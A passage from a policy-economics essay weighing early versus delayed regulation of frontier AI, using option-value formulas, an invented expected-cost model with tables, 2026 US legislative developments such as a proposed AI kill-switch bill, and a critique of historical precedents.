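Pindyck calculates how much the unrecoverable cost of a policy should delay it. In his basic model, the harm from each unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably. A government should adopt the policy only when that harm reaches the level an ordinary cost-benefit test requires, multiplied by

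γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the yearly discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. This form of the equation assumes the harm has no upward or downward trend. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, γ is 2, so the harm should be twice as large as the ordinary test requires. With σ at 40%, it should be about 3.7 times as large. These multipliers suit damage that builds up gradually but are a poor guide to a sudden catastrophe.

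Economists disagree about which irreversibility usually matters more. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims counts political inflexibility among the costs that are hard to reverse and writes that these costs often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) cites climate change studies that found the opposite for realistic figures. It also gives a general rule that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and damage comes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and a sudden tipping point may be near.

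Frontier AI involves both kinds of irreversibility. Developers can't recall published weights, and a licensing agency may develop habits and acquire staff and licence holders who want to keep it. So option value doesn't automatically favour either side in the dispute over timing.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that a danger from frontier models is real with probability 0.1 and would cost 1,000 if nobody prevented it. The unit could be billions of dollars. An early rule costs 20 and prevents the harm. A late rule costs 40, because companies have to change products that people already use. The government pays for the late rule only if the danger is real and it responds in time, and q is the chance that evidence and action both come in time. The expected cost of waiting is

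0.1 × [40q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 100 − 96q

The early rule costs less than waiting if q is below about 0.83. If q is 0.7, waiting costs 32.8, so even a government that would probably respond in time does better to act early. A reporting duty that costs 2 and raises q to 0.9 would reverse this result, because it reduces the total cost of waiting to 15.6, less than the cost of the early rule.

| Choice | Expected cost |
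|---|---|
| Wait, with reports (q = 0.9) | 15.6 |
| Adopt an early rule that works | 20 |
| Adopt an early rule with a 30% chance of missing the danger and a 70% chance of correction in time | 29.8 |
| Wait, without reports (q = 0.7) | 32.8 |
| Adopt an early rule that works but costs another 20 if the danger is not real, because nobody can repeal it | 38 |
| Adopt an early rule with a 30% chance of missing the danger and no correction | 50 |

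Early rules often miss the danger, as the law on digital tape recorders did. If the early rule has a 30% chance of missing and nobody corrects it, the expected cost is 20 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 50, which is higher than the cost of waiting. But if the government keeps a 70% chance of noticing the mistake and adding the late rule in time, the expected cost falls to 29.8. The early rule has a lower expected cost than waiting without reports if the chance of correction is above about 60%. That chance could be lower than the 70% assumed for a government that waits, because people may stop looking for a danger once they think a law covers it.

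An early rule that works perfectly can also be a mistake if it is hard to repeal, which is why Collingridge argued for corrigible decisions. In the model, there is a 90% chance that the danger isn't real. If it isn't, and the rule costs another 20 before anyone repeals it, the rule's expected cost rises by 18, to 38.

The results depend heavily on the probability that the danger is real. If that probability is 0.02 or less, the early rule never does better than waiting, even if the government is certain to respond too late. At 0.05, the early rule does better only if q is below about 0.63. At 0.2, it does better unless q is above about 0.94.

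*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on the duty to regulate AI under international law, reports an argument from critics that combines two of these quantities. The critics say the threat is unlikely and not imminent, so governments should postpone rules until regulators have "greater knowledge". If the danger is unlikely enough, waiting is better whatever regulators learn. Otherwise, the critics also need a reason to expect the knowledge to arrive in time.

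### Evidence and action

The quantity q combines two chances. One, e, is the chance that convincing evidence arrives in time. The other, a, is the chance that the government then acts in time:

q = e × a

A reporting duty raises only e. The next table supposes that it raises e from 0.75 to 0.95 and still costs 2.

| Chance that the government acts on the evidence (a) | Cost of waiting without reports | Cost of waiting with reports |
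|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 31.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.75 | 46.0 | 33.6 |
| 0.50 | 64.0 | 56.4 |

Reports save money in every row, but only in the first row does waiting with reports cost less than the early rule, which costs 20. Waiting with reports is the less expensive option only if q is above about 0.85, and q can't be that high if the government's chance of acting on perfect evidence is lower than 0.85. The earlier figure of 15.6 therefore assumed a government that acts at least 90% of the time.

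*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. They can deploy it now, wait, or pay a limited amount for a trial, which is worthwhile only if it improves a later decision. The paper also cites a warning from management research that waiting counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and a real decision still to make. A government that couldn't pass a law after seeing the evidence would not be preserving an option by waiting.

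Congress's record in 2026 suggests that a was well below 0.95. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a report relayed by Lau and colleagues.

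Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Four months later it was still in committee. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack that prompted it, which shows that legislators can leave gaps in a rule even when they write it after seeing evidence.

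Other proposals would raise *a* by giving officials powers in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three plans that members of Congress were considering in early December, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model. Under one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Building capacity in advance, as Winter and Bullock propose, could raise both *e* and *a*.

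The administration can move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that the September accord, which also called for outside auditors, is voluntary.

A severe crisis would probably make governments act faster. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes in international institutions require one, as the creation of the League of Nations and the United Nations did. But if the crisis is the harm that the rule should have prevented, the evidence it provides comes too late to count towards e, even though it raises the chance of action.

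### What the model leaves out

In the model, the chance of learning is the same whatever companies do. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption, that information about a wild area would arrive whether or not anyone developed it. But people learn a lot about an AI model by using it. An early ban could prevent that learning, while a rule that allowed a limited release might produce evidence at a tolerable risk. The National Institutes of Health took this kind of approach when it let biologists study recombinant DNA under containment.

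The model also assumes that a late rule works if the government adopts it in time. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, where closing borders can help before the disease spreads but is much less effective afterwards. The case for strong action can therefore weaken even as the evidence improves. If a late AI rule worked only half the time, waiting would be far worse, and even a government that always responded in time would do better with the early rule.

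In the model, a pause or a slower schedule is also useful only if people do something with the time they gain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this with a developer that can use its computing power either to advance AI or to make it safer, but does not know how productive the safety research will be. If the research goes badly, a rule that limits risk could delay development for a long time, because it leaves the date open, while a rule that fixes the date could let it arrive before the system is safe.

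The model has a single government, but countries compete. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that this rivalry makes the dilemma worse. Governments may exaggerate or ignore a risk to gain an advantage, and trade barriers make it harder for them to learn from one another's rules. An early rule in one country could also send AI work to another without reducing the danger. But a country that tests a rule first gives the others evidence.

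Finally, the model adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. Companies would bear much of the loss from an early rule, while the public would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. Two people could accept every number in the model and still disagree about the rule because they care about different losses. Officials could also abuse a power to halt AI systems, and the loss of 20 that the model assigns to the early rule doesn't include that risk.

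### The trouble with precedents

The missing numbers are harder to estimate from history than the debate suggests, because people remember technologies that caused great harm or provoked great arguments, which makes the famous cases a biased sample. Suppose governments wait to regulate 100 technologies, with the model's probabilities. About 90 prove harmless, seven are dangerous but are controlled in time, and three do serious damage. Later writers discuss mostly those three, so their readers conclude that waiting nearly always fails.

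The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If an early rule stops a useful technology, hardly anyone notices the loss, and if it prevents a disaster, people may decide there was never any danger. A fair test would start from a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. Neither the nine cases in the first table nor Parson's were chosen that way.

Writers with different aims choose different cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which calls for restraint, describes a history of overreaction in which enthusiasm for a new technology gives way to panic and legal suppression. Casper and colleagues use tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s as warnings about delay. Both histories may be accurate, but neither shows how often each mistake occurs.

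Chesterman gives one example of regulating too early and one of regulating too late. He thinks the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and that governments let social media do harm through two decades of inaction. But the stem-cell case may instead show that a country can restrict research early and still leave other ways to pursue it. President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing lines of embryonic stem cells but did not ban privately funded work, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field.

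The older cases in the table can also be read in opposing ways. The limits on recombinant DNA can look prudent or excessive. Nuclear power can be a warning against promoting a technology too early or against regulating it too heavily. The early internet's growth supports light rules, but Congress could not easily change those rules later, which is a reason to avoid them. Regret over social media can support early rules, or show how hard it would have been to choose one.

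Scholars can disagree about a single well-documented case. Parson lists the ozone layer among the difficult and contentious problems, because the mechanism was new and industry already relied on the chemicals. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited those chemicals, as proof that swift action is possible, and his source is a book by Parson. The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland published their discovery, which was fast for an environmental treaty but would be very slow for AI.

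Chesterman also quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who complains that responses to AI often rest on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". An analogy is less shallow when it concerns a specific mechanism. Comparing nuclear material with model weights, for instance, is useful because it shows why inspectors could miss a stolen copy.

Precedents are probably most useful for estimating *a*, the chance that a government acts in time, because legislatures change more slowly than technologies do. The first revision of the recombinant DNA guidelines and California's disclosure law after the 2024 veto each took 15 months. But an average of completed reforms like these would make governments look faster than they are, because it leaves out efforts that haven't succeeded. Congress, for example, has debated a general privacy law since at least 2000 and still hasn't passed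 one.
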